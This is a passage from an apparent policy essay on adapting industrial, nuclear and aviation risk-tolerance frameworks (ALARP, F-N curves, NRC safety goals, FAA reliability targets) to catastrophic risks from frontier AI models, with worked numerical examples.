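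Under HSE's framework, the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies to risks below the line, though inspectors usually won't ask for further precautions. This seems the right way to use a numerical threshold. A regulator can use it to decide which risks deserve a detailed analysis, but it is a poor reason to skip a cheap safeguard, particularly one that protects billions of people.

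### Gross disproportion, step by step

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a safeguard only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under the rule "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a company must adopt the safeguard unless its cost exceeds its benefit multiplied by a "disproportion factor", which is always at least 1.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's guidance on these calculations, gives the example of a chemical plant that could explode. An explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of one is 1 in 100,000 each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. How much should the company be willing to spend to eliminate the risk?

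The first step is to put a value on the harm. The draft uses £1.25 million for each death prevented, £140,000 for a serious injury and £11,000 for a slight one. The figure for a death measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of anyone's life. The second step is to multiply each value by the number of people affected, the yearly probability and the 25 years. This gives £6,250 for the deaths, £1,400 for the serious injuries and £550 for the slight ones, or £8,200 in total. The last step is to multiply the total by the disproportion factor. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000. It must therefore buy a safeguard that costs £30,000, even though that is more than three times the benefit, but it can refuse one that costs £200,000.

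The sum is small because the explosion is so unlikely. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. But the second claim depends on how likely the explosion is, which the example leaves out. At the chemical plant's odds and over the same 25 years, preventing such an explosion is worth about £47,000. Even with a factor of 10, the company could refuse to spend more than about £470,000.

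The courts have never given authoritative guidance on how large the factor should be, and HSE has no formula for it. The factor should rise with the size of the risk and the severity of the possible accident. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA recommends 10 for pipelines. Ireland's utilities regulator requires a factor of at least 2, and companies must give a robust justification for using less than 10.

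UKOPA's guide shows how much the choice matters. It values preventing a death at £2.5 million and works through four ways of protecting two imaginary pipelines. "Slabbing" means laying protective slabs over the pipe.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Cost per death prevented | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban pipeline: slabbing | £3,125 | £8.6 million | 3.4 |
| Suburban pipeline: more patrols | £2,700 | £10.2 million | 4.1 |
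| Rural pipeline: slabbing | £9,375 | £25.4 million | 10.1 |
| Rural pipeline: thicker pipe | £25,000 | £62.3 million | 24.9 |

With a factor of 10, the suburban operator must do more, the thicker pipe cannot be justified, and the rural slabs are borderline. UKOPA tells the rural operator to check its assumptions before rejecting the slabs. With HSE's factor of 2 for low public risks, neither operator would have to do anything.

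HSE does not let a company use such a calculation to justify an intolerable risk or, on its own, to show that a risk is ALARP. The company also has to test how the result changes when the inputs change. The draft checklist warns that inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If they are, and the company has not used the most cautious values, a cost only slightly over the limit is not a compelling reason to reject a safety measure.

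### A hypothetical AI safeguard

No AI company is known to have published an ALARP calculation for a catastrophe, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10,000 people, or 10 expected deaths a year. A safeguard would halve that probability, preventing 5 expected deaths a year. If preventing a death is valued at $13 million, the safeguard's yearly benefit is $65 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must adopt the safeguard if it costs up to 10 times that benefit, or $650 million a year. If the safeguard costs $20 million, the company has to spend only that amount.

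The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities. The safeguard halves the risk each time.

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Expected deaths prevented per year | Ceiling with a factor of 2 | Ceiling with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | $130 million | $650 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $13 million | $65 million |
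| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | $1.3 million | $6.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005 | $130,000 | $650,000 |

Each tenfold change in the probability changes the ceiling tenfold, and the ceiling changes even faster if the company uses a smaller factor for smaller risks, as HSE's inspectors do. If one honest analyst puts the risk at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the first could conclude that the company must spend billions and the second that it must spend little more than a million. The value placed on a death has a smaller effect on the ceiling. UKOPA's value of £2.5 million would give a ceiling of £125 million in the original case, roughly a quarter of the dollar figure.

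AI risk estimates can easily be this uncertain. If the $650 million ceiling had the same proportional uncertainty as Righetti's estimate of deaths from AI-assisted epidemics, it could be anywhere from about $56 million to $14 billion. Under HSE's advice to err on the side of safety, a company could not convincingly refuse a safeguard that cost less than $14 billion a year. ALARP can still produce a decision from numbers this poor, but the decision depends mostly on who has the burden of proof.

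In the original case, the ten expected deaths a year are spread over eight billion people, so each person's risk is far inside the broadly acceptable band. The ALARP calculation could still justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars to reduce that risk.

### Which costs an AI company could count

British regulators wrote their rules about costs for factories and pipelines, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. HSE lets a company count what it costs to install, run and maintain a safeguard, along with any productivity lost as a direct result. For an AI company, this would presumably include the computing cost of a classifier and the profit lost when customers leave because it blocks harmless questions. The company would have to subtract any savings, such as the cost of incidents the safeguard prevents. It could not argue that it was unable to afford the safeguard, because HSE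 holds every company to the same standard.

The cost of a delay is harder to estimate. UKOPA's copy of the checklist separates lost production from deferred production. An operator that stops pumping oil while engineers repair a platform can still sell that oil afterwards, so it can count little more than the interest on the late income. An AI company might delay a model for three months when it would have earned $100 million a month. If the income only arrives late, the cost at 5% interest is a little under $4 million. If a newer model will replace this one on the same date regardless, the company never gets that income back, and the cost is $300 million. Models go out of date quickly, so a company could often fairly claim a cost near the larger figure. But it would also have to show that it couldn't have avoided the delay by starting the safety work earlier.

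Falling behind a rival might count as a cost of a safeguard to the extent that it means lost sales. But if every company has to adopt the same safeguard, none falls behind the others, and most of this cost disappears. This is a reason to bind the whole industry at once, though rivals in countries with no such rule could still get ahead.

AI companies sometimes also argue that if a careful company slows down, a careless one will take the lead and make the world less safe. HSE considered a similar argument about railways, that higher fares might push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. It concluded that a railway operator need not consider this, since the operator controls only one of the many things that affect how people travel. HSE leaves such questions to the government. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not refuse a safeguard because of what a competitor might do.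 A government could consider that danger, and would have less reason than the company to exaggerate it.

The biggest problem is the treatment of users. Under the draft checklist, a company can count only its own costs, not the public's. If a stricter biology filter on Claude Fable 5 delayed a medical discovery, Anthropic could count the harm to patients only as lost sales. HSE can consider more than this when it writes regulations, and an AI regulator would need to do the same. Koessler and colleagues treat how much weight to give the costs of safeguards as one of the value judgements behind any risk limit, so a regulator should at least state which costs it has included.

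### What could replace good practice

In most cases nobody has to do this arithmetic. HSE compares a company's precautions with good practice, meaning standards that it has discussed with employers, unions and specialists and recognised as satisfying the law. A company that wants to do something else must show that its method works at least as well. Good practice can eventually become law, as it did in the pottery industry. Glazes containing raw lead had poisoned workers. Manufacturers developed safer glazes, and using the safer glazes became accepted practice and then a legal requirement.

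Little of this exists for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues find that most AI risk management standards were written for narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus about frontier models. Industry groups, government institutes and regulators in several countries have issued guidance, but some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management.

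Copying the most careful company would not settle what is reasonably practicable. HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a high standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. A weak safeguard also doesn't become good practice just because every company uses it. Someone with authority has to examine the practice and endorse it. Until that happens for AI, companies' own safety frameworks are better treated as proposals for good practice.

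For a new technology, HSE expects a company to follow whatever good practice applies and then work out from first principles what else it could do. HSE presumes the company will do those things too. An AI company might first adopt ordinary computer security, then consider each further safeguard, such as a classifier or identity checks for users, and write down why any it rejected was grossly disproportionate. Outsiders could then challenge those reasons, even if they were rough.

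### Objections

Critics can fairly call the rule vague. Whether UKOPA's pipelines pass depends on a factor that no court has fixed, and UKOPA (2025) has asked HSE to be more specific about which benefits a company should include. Judges were also divided in 2011, when the UK Supreme Court decided by three to two that a knitting factory had not broken a "reasonably practicable" duty to a worker who had lost some of her hearing.

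HSE replies that vagueness lets companies find better or cheaper ways of controlling a risk, and that good practice settles most cases anyway. That flexibility would suit AI, where detailed rules might be obsolete within months, but AI has too little good practice to settle most cases. An AI regulator that adopted ALARP would need to publish its own disproportion factor and value for a death, or companies would choose convenient ones.

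If preventing a death is valued at £2.5 million and a company must spend up to ten times the benefit, it may have to spend £25 million to prevent one expected death. Economists may object that this is too cautious, because the same money might prevent ten deaths elsewhere. But a company that refuses a safeguard is unlikely to spend the savings that way. The bias towards safety also protects people who bear the danger without sharing in the profit, and it leaves room for errors in the estimates. HSE stresses that ALARP doesn't require every possible precaution, or even the best available one.

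The objection is stronger for AI safeguards that take useful services away from the public. If a company multiplies the benefit of a filter by ten and leaves out the patients whose treatment the filter delays, the rule could require a filter that causes more deaths than it prevents. A regulator could avoid this by counting both the deaths caused and the deaths prevented before applying any factor.

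ALARP has no fixed stopping point. A company can meet the standard this year and fail it next year because someone has invented a cheaper safeguard. HSE says, however, that companies need only review their precautions from time to time, that it may not be reasonably practicable to bring old equipment up to modern standards, and that controls can be relaxed if a risk proves smaller than people thought. For AI, a moving standard seems an advantage, since the models and the methods of attacking them keep changing.

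The lack of a stopping point is more dangerous when every effective safeguard is impossibly expensive, because the cost comparison alone would then let a company run an enormous risk. HSE prevents this with its upper limit, and Britain has banned a few substances on similar grounds. One is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that passes straight from solid to vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control.

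An AI regulator would need an upper limit too, and a useful one would have to depend on how many people a single event could kill. The regulator could not simply adopt HSE's limit for individuals. If a type of catastrophe killed 10,000 people at random each time, it would have to happen 80 times a year before the average person's risk reached 1 in 10,000.

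## How are limits set for accidents that kill many people at once?

Regulators of chemical plants already have limits that tighten as the possible death toll rises. They draw these limits on an F-N curve, a graph of the expected frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The idea goes back to 1967, when F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, plotted possible reactor accidents by their frequency and the amount of radioactive iodine they would release. Farmer then drew a limit line across the graph, so that larger releases had to be rarer. Later analysts plotted deaths instead of iodine.

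### Building the curve

An analyst starts by listing possible accidents at a site and estimating how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. This table gives such estimates for an invented chemical plant.

| Accident | Deaths | Expected number per 100,000 years | Expected number per 100,000 years with at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fire | 2 | 200 | 251 |
| Tank explosion | 10 | 40 | 51 |
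| Gas leak by day | 50 | 10 | 11 |
| Gas leak at night | 400 | 1 | 1 |

The last column gives the F-N curve. The analyst fills it in from the bottom, adding the frequency of each accident to the frequencies of all the deadlier ones. A night-time leak also kills at least 50 people, so the figure for 50 deaths is 10 plus 1. On a graph, the curve descends to the right in steps. If the frequencies weren't added, a company could make a large danger look small by splitting it into many very rare scenarios.

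The regulator's limit usually has the form F(N) = C/Nᵃ. C is the highest yearly frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and the exponent *a* determines how fast the limit tightens as the death toll N rises. Analysts plot the limit on logarithmic axes, where each step is a factor of ten, so it becomes a straight line with a slope of −a. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If *a* is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls the first kind of line risk neutral and the second risk averse. A plant passes if its whole staircase stays below the line.

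### The British and Dutch lines

HSE gives only one point on the British line. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people has more than a 1-in-5,000 chance each year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. The British limit is therefore based on a political decision about one place, where the industry already existed. The line through that point with a slope of −1 is 0.01/N.

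The Dutch limit for a single facility is a yearly chance of 0.001/N² for accidents that kill N or more people. At 50 deaths, that is 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than the British limit, and the gap widens as the death toll rises. The invented plant passes the British test at every step. Its expected rate of accidents with at least 50 deaths is 11 per 100,000 years, compared with a British limit of 20 and a Dutch limit of 0.04. That rate is 275 times the Dutch limit.

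Dutch officials never treated their line as a hard limit. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local governments from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, describes it as a guide value that left municipalities some discretion. According to TU Delft, authorities had to justify accepting even risks below the line.

The Netherlands has since moved away from the curve. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet for the Dutch emergency services, says the new Environment and Planning Act no longer prescribes it, though authorities must still consider the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people. They now work mainly with maps of the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Rijksoverheid's *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a letter to parliament, says the act takes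 effect on 1 January 2024. The government made the change because an evaluation found that the curve and its terminology did not match how officials and residents thought about danger. That mismatch is a serious defect in a limit if the public is supposed to judge which risks are tolerable.

Limits in other countries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. In their examples, the looser limit is Britain's for transporting dangerous substances, and the stricter is Switzerland's for fixed installations and tunnels. The levels considered unacceptable are just as far apart, at 1 in 10,000 in Britain and 1 in a billion in Switzerland.

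Some of this hundred-thousandfold difference may come from what each limit covers, since a transport network involves more activity than a single tunnel. But it's hard to believe that scope explains all of it, or that the Swiss value lives 100,000 times as highly as the British do. There is no single international limit for large disasters that an AI regulator could copy.

### Is one large disaster worse than many small ones?

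The main argument for a steep line is that a disaster does damage beyond the individual deaths. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a thesis on Dutch safety policy, reports the view that larger accidents increasingly impair a community's ability to function socially and economically. A town that loses a tenth of its people in one night may lose most of its nurses and firefighters when the survivors need them. If the same number of deaths were spread over 20 years, the town would have time to replace those workers.

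A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences derived a steep line in a different way. It proposed a national limit on expected deaths plus three times their standard deviation, which measures how much the death toll varies from year to year. Suppose one site has a 1-in-100 yearly chance of killing one person and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 at the first and 1 at the second. For a rare accident that kills N people, the standard deviation is roughly N times the square root of the probability. To keep it constant as N grows, the probability must fall with the square of N, which gives an exponent of 2. TU Delft shows that the committee's formula reproduces the Dutch line if 1,000 independent sites share the national limit.

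Critics doubt that any exponent can capture the social damage. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, drew on several empirical studies to argue that the number of deaths is a poor guide to an accident's wider impact. Much of that impact depends on what people think the accident reveals about future danger, as at Three Mile Island. They proposed replacing formulas based only on the number of deaths with detailed models of the events likely to follow an accident.

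*F-N Criterion lines*, by the engineering consultant Høj, shows what the exponents imply in money. Høj starts with a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing a single death. With an exponent of 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as 7 trillion francs, or 7 billion per death. With an exponent of 3, the same accident counts as 7,000 trillion francs, at least 70 times what the world produces in a year.

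A steep line can also increase total deaths if it leads a regulator to make companies spend more to prevent one disaster with 100 deaths than to prevent 200 separate deaths. The regulator could instead count the social damage directly. If an epidemic would kill a million people and the collapse of hospitals would kill another million, the analyst can enter two million deaths and use a risk-neutral line. That estimate would be uncertain, but other people could check its assumptions, which they can't do with an exponent of 2.

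### Inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines can also lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Decisions can be unreasonable because, whatever the line's slope, the verdict depends only on the point where a site's curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it most. Høj compares two systems that just meet a limit of 0.01/N. One has a single possible accident and touches the line once, with 0.01 expected deaths a year. The other touches it at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000 and has 0.075 expected deaths a year. They are equally acceptable under the rule, though the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average.

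*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example of inconsistency, using deliberately large numbers. Every operator in the example is limited to an average of 1/N accidents a year with N or more deaths. One operator averages one accident every 10 years, always with 10 deaths, and another averages one every 100 years, always with 100 deaths, so both are exactly at the limit.

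Suppose the two operators merge and change nothing else. Accidents with at least 10 deaths now happen 0.11 times a year, because the larger accidents count too. If the regulator keeps the limit at 1/N, the merged company fails, because it may have only 0.1 such accidents a year. If the regulator adds the two old limits together, the new limit of 2/N allows 0.2. The company is then at 55% of its limit, and both kinds of accident could become about 80% more frequent before it failed. Expected deaths would rise from 2 a year to about 3.6. The merger itself changes nobody's risk, but two operators that each passed can become one company that either fails or is allowed to cause more deaths.

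Companies could exploit this in the other direction. Jongejan notes that a plant over the limit might pass if its owner split it into smaller legal entities. Dutch rules originally made this difficult by requiring each new entity to meet the individual-risk limit for its neighbours, but the government dropped that provision in 2004. An AI company might similarly divide one model into several specialised products and have each assessed separately.

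Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises the average harm from accidents. Averages can be added together, so mergers and splits don't change the total. A regulator could still give large accidents extra weight before averaging, but it would have to defend that weight. HSE admits that F-N curves have drawbacks but has found them helpful "in the absence of much else". That seems a fair defence if officials use the line to decide which sites need closer examination, as the Dutch did, but a weaker one if crossing the line automatically closes a plant or blocks a model.

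### Extending the lines to a million deaths

The table shows the highest yearly chance each line would allow if the two formulas were extended to the death tolls that people fear from AI.

| Deaths in one event | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
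| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

At a million deaths, the Dutch line allows one event in more than 70,000 times the age of the universe. No developer could show that a model was that safe, because the chance of a mistake in the safety analysis would be far greater than the limit. Høj's method gives an equally strange result. With an exponent of 2, an event that killed a million people would count as 7 × 10¹⁸ francs, or at least 70,000 years of the world's economic output.

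The British line is easier to take seriously, but it is still far below current estimates of the danger. The 46 experts on biological risk typically put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI. The original 0.3% is 30,000 times what the British line would allow, and the increase with more capable AI is 120,000 times what it would allow. The comparison is imperfect because the experts' forecast covers every model and attacker in the world, while the British line covers one industrial site. But adjusting for that would close the gap only if the risk were divided among thousands of models.

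Neither line was meant for this purpose. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may be wrong for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It is surely even less suited to software used worldwide. The British line is anchored at 50 deaths, and extending it to a million assumes that the same slope holds for tolls 20,000 times as large. A chemical plant can kill only people nearby, so its regulators had little reason to consider what the formula implied for a million deaths.

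Another difficulty is that activities differ in size. Jongejan objects to giving the same limit to sites of different sizes, and suggests dividing a national limit among them according to the cost of reducing the risk at each. A frontier model with hundreds of millions of users might reasonably get a larger share than one chemical plant. If a regulator treated it as equivalent to 1,000 plants, the British limit for a million deaths would become 1 in 100,000 a year. The Dutch limit matches a formula that assumes 1,000 sites share a national limit. If ten frontier models shared that limit instead, each could have a 1-in-10-trillion chance a year of causing a million deaths. These adjustments are guesses, and they raise the British limit by a factor of 1,000 and the Dutch limit by a factor of 100.

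### Cutting the curve off

Some regulators use a vertical cut-off to stop the line before it reaches such numbers. The cut-off forbids any accident above a certain size, however improbable. Hong Kong's guidelines for hazardous installations set it at 1,000 deaths. One reason for such a rule is that, as HSE writes, society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk at any probability. Another is that regulators need not argue over probabilities that nobody can estimate. But a company can rarely prove that a disaster is impossible, so a strict cut-off at a million deaths could prohibit every AI model that might conceivably cause a disaster that large, including human extinction.

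The other way is to ignore accidents below a certain probability. In 2020, Dutch officials designing the new danger maps planned to leave out accidents with a yearly chance below 1 in a billion, and were still discussing whether to raise that floor to 1 in 100 million. The old Dutch line reaches 1 in a billion at 1,000 deaths, so a regulator who ignored anything less likely would never need the part of the line beyond 1,000 deaths. The British line reaches 1 in a billion at 10 million deaths.

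For AI, these two cut-offs could lead to opposite decisions about the same model. If its developer estimated a 1-in-2-billion yearly chance of a million deaths, a vertical cut-off would block the model, while a floor at 1 in a billion would exclude that risk from the assessment. The floor would also give the developer a strong incentive to produce an estimate just below it.

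## How did nuclear and aviation regulators choose their numbers?

The formulas for chemical plants give absurd results when applied to accidents that kill a million people, but regulators of reactors and airliners have used limits on very rare accidents for decades. American nuclear regulators set their limit as a small share of the risks people already faced. Aviation regulators took the accident rate of existing aircraft and divided it among the possible causes. Both choices required much judgement, and neither industry relies on its numbers alone.

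### The American reactor goals

For about 20 years, American officials licensed reactors without putting a number on the risk. They imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of protection, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until a government study in 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. The 1975 study used probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.

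After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety drafted a first set of goals in 1980, partly by comparing nuclear power with coal. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little over a year's output from a large power station. It proposed that a nuclear plant cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two, for the same amount of electricity.

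The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, wanted to limit an individual's yearly risk of death to 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. The NRC held two workshops, published a draft in 1982, tested a revised version for two years and adopted its final policy in August 1986.

The policy has two qualitative goals. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear power plants. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other risks.

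The NRC chose 0.1% as its measure of "significant." For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of a prompt death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these shares into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. These figures imply yearly background risks of 1 in 2,000 for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancers.

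The 0.1% figure is easy to misread. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) write in *Affirmative safety*, a proposal for regulating advanced AI, that nuclear plants must keep the risk of fatalities below 0.1%. They explain in a footnote that this means 0.1% of certain other risks. An absolute 0.1% chance of death per year would be 2,000 times the NRC's limit on prompt deaths.

The NRC chose 0.1% because it believed people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about a risk that small. It added that a somewhat larger risk would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry had argued for 1%, which they thought more realistic. The 0.1% figure, like HSE's one in a million, was a round number based on judgement.

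The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer limit is worded as a risk to a population but is in effect a limit on individual risk, because it doesn't depend on how many people live near the plant. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, but said it would do everything necessary to keep them very low.

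### Why the NRC needed substitutes

To check a plant against a limit of 5 deaths in 10 million, an analyst has to estimate how often the core would be damaged, whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how quickly the neighbours would leave. Each estimate adds uncertainty, and several depend more on the site than on the reactor. In 1996 the advisory committee called it impractical to rely only on the health limits for routine decisions about individual plants.

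NRC staff therefore adopted two substitutes that come earlier in the chain.

| What the NRC measures | Limit per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large release of radioactive material before neighbours can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 |
| Fatal cancer, for a person within 10 miles | 2 in 1 million |
| Prompt death, for an average person within a mile | 5 in 10 million |

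The limit on core damage had several supporters in the early 1980s. The Atomic Industrial Forum reasoned that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island should happen only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to be running. With 300 reactors, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year would mean one such accident about every 33 years.

NRC staff used existing risk assessments to find a limit on large early releases that would keep prompt deaths within the health limit. The release limit is 20 times the health limit, so a plant that meets the release limit also meets the health limit if a large early release would kill, on average, no more than about 1 in 20 of the people within a mile. If evacuation were slower than the analysts expected, a plant could meet the release limit and still exceed the health limit.

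An earlier substitute had failed. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". After years of trying to define it, staff concluded in 1993 that any definition, at that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits. The NRC abandoned the attempt because such a strict substitute would have amounted to a new policy that nobody had openly chosen. A substitute that is too lax can also set a policy that nobody openly chose. Capability thresholds for AI models are also substitutes for risk, and Koessler and colleagues consider it unclear whether these thresholds keep the risk acceptable.

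The NRC has never licensed reactors by these numbers. In 1990 it decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC presumes a plant provides if it complies with the detailed regulations. The advisory committee proposed using the goals to judge the regulations, by checking whether the plants built under them were safe enough as a group. This seems the most useful part of the American approach for AI. A regulator that used a risk limit to test its rulebook could tolerate a bad estimate for one model, unlike a regulator that approved or blocked each model on a single estimate.

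### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 1986 policy had not changed by August 2025, when the NRC published its history. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* reports that the NRC published rules for a new route to a licence, known as Part 53, on 30 March 2026. The rules give probabilistic risk assessment a central role and let applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, which leaves room for alternatives to the 1986 health limits. Some commenters wanted to replace the overall risk measure with a general duty to protect the public. The NRC (2026) refused, but added that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough".

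The rules on routine radiation exposure are separate from the accident goals and are changing more. American regulations have long combined a maximum dose with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), much like Britain's ALARP. ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which holds that harm is proportional to dose, so no dose is completely safe. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the model. The Energy Department then dropped ALARA from its own rules.

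In July 2026 the NRC also proposed removing ALARA from its radiation protection rules. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says the proposal could be the most significant revision of the radiation standards since 1991. The dose limits would stay the same, and National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) notes that the NRC would keep the linear model but apply it more narrowly. In place of ALARA, facilities would have to take stronger precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the final rules were due in November.

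The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The Union of Concerned Scientists objects, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, that the NRC confirmed the science behind the linear model while discarding the principle built on it.

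The critics' argument is stronger, because the dose limits alone are not very strict. American workers may receive up to 5 rem a year. Radiation specialists commonly assume that 100 rem adds about a 5% chance of fatal cancer, so each year of work at the limit would add roughly a 1-in-400 chance. That is two and a half times the risk that HSE considers unacceptable for workers. Most workers receive far less than 5 rem, partly because of the duty to keep reducing doses.

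### One in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any "catastrophic failure condition" in an airliner to be extremely improbable, which it takes to mean a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as a total loss of steering, whatever combination of faults causes it. The FAA's guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, dates from August 2024 and replaced the 1988 version. European regulators use the same figure, and their guidance explains how it was derived.

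Aviation regulators began with the historical record, in which serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one in 10 million flight-hours. The regulators decided that a new aircraft should do no worse. But a manufacturer couldn't tell whether an aircraft met this target until it had analysed every system. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight-hours.

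The European guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each just within its limit, together they would cause a serious accident every million hours, which equals the historical rate from all causes combined. The regulators also chose their starting point by assuming, as Starr had, that an existing accident rate was acceptable.

Less serious failures have looser limits.

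| Category | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | more work for the crew, discomfort or minor injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA also requires that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. This protects passengers if an engineer's estimate of how likely one part is to fail is badly wrong.

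### Why testing cannot confirm the numbers

To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take more than 340,000 years with one machine, or 34 years with 10,000 machines running day and night, by which time the design would be obsolete. Similarly, to confirm the 1-in-10,000 nuclear limit, about 100 reactors, roughly as many as the United States has, would need to run for 300 years without core damage.

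Engineers get around this for hardware by testing the parts. If each of two pumps fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since one flood or careless repair could disable both pumps.

Software reliability is harder to demonstrate, because software doesn't wear out but fails when it meets a situation that its designers handled wrongly. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, researchers at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not demonstrate such low failure rates for software. Running several versions written by separate teams would not solve the problem, because engineers could multiply the versions' failure rates only if the versions failed independently, and confirming that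 would take just as much testing.

This matters for AI because a company may want to multiply the failure rates of its safeguards. If a classifier misses 1 dangerous request in 100 and the model itself wrongly answers 1 in 100, the company might conclude that only 1 in 10,000 gets through both. But a request disguised well enough to get past the classifier may also get past the model, so the true rate could be close to 1 in 100.

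Aviation regulators responded by requiring a software development process whose strictness depends on how bad a failure would be, rather than a failure probability. Under DO-178C, the standard the FAA recognises, software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives. For example, developers must trace every requirement through to the code and its tests, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting all 71 gives a company good evidence of careful work, but not of a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

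### The Boeing 737 MAX

This approach depends on putting each failure in the right category. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. It relied on one sensor at a time, and pushed the nose down automatically when that sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

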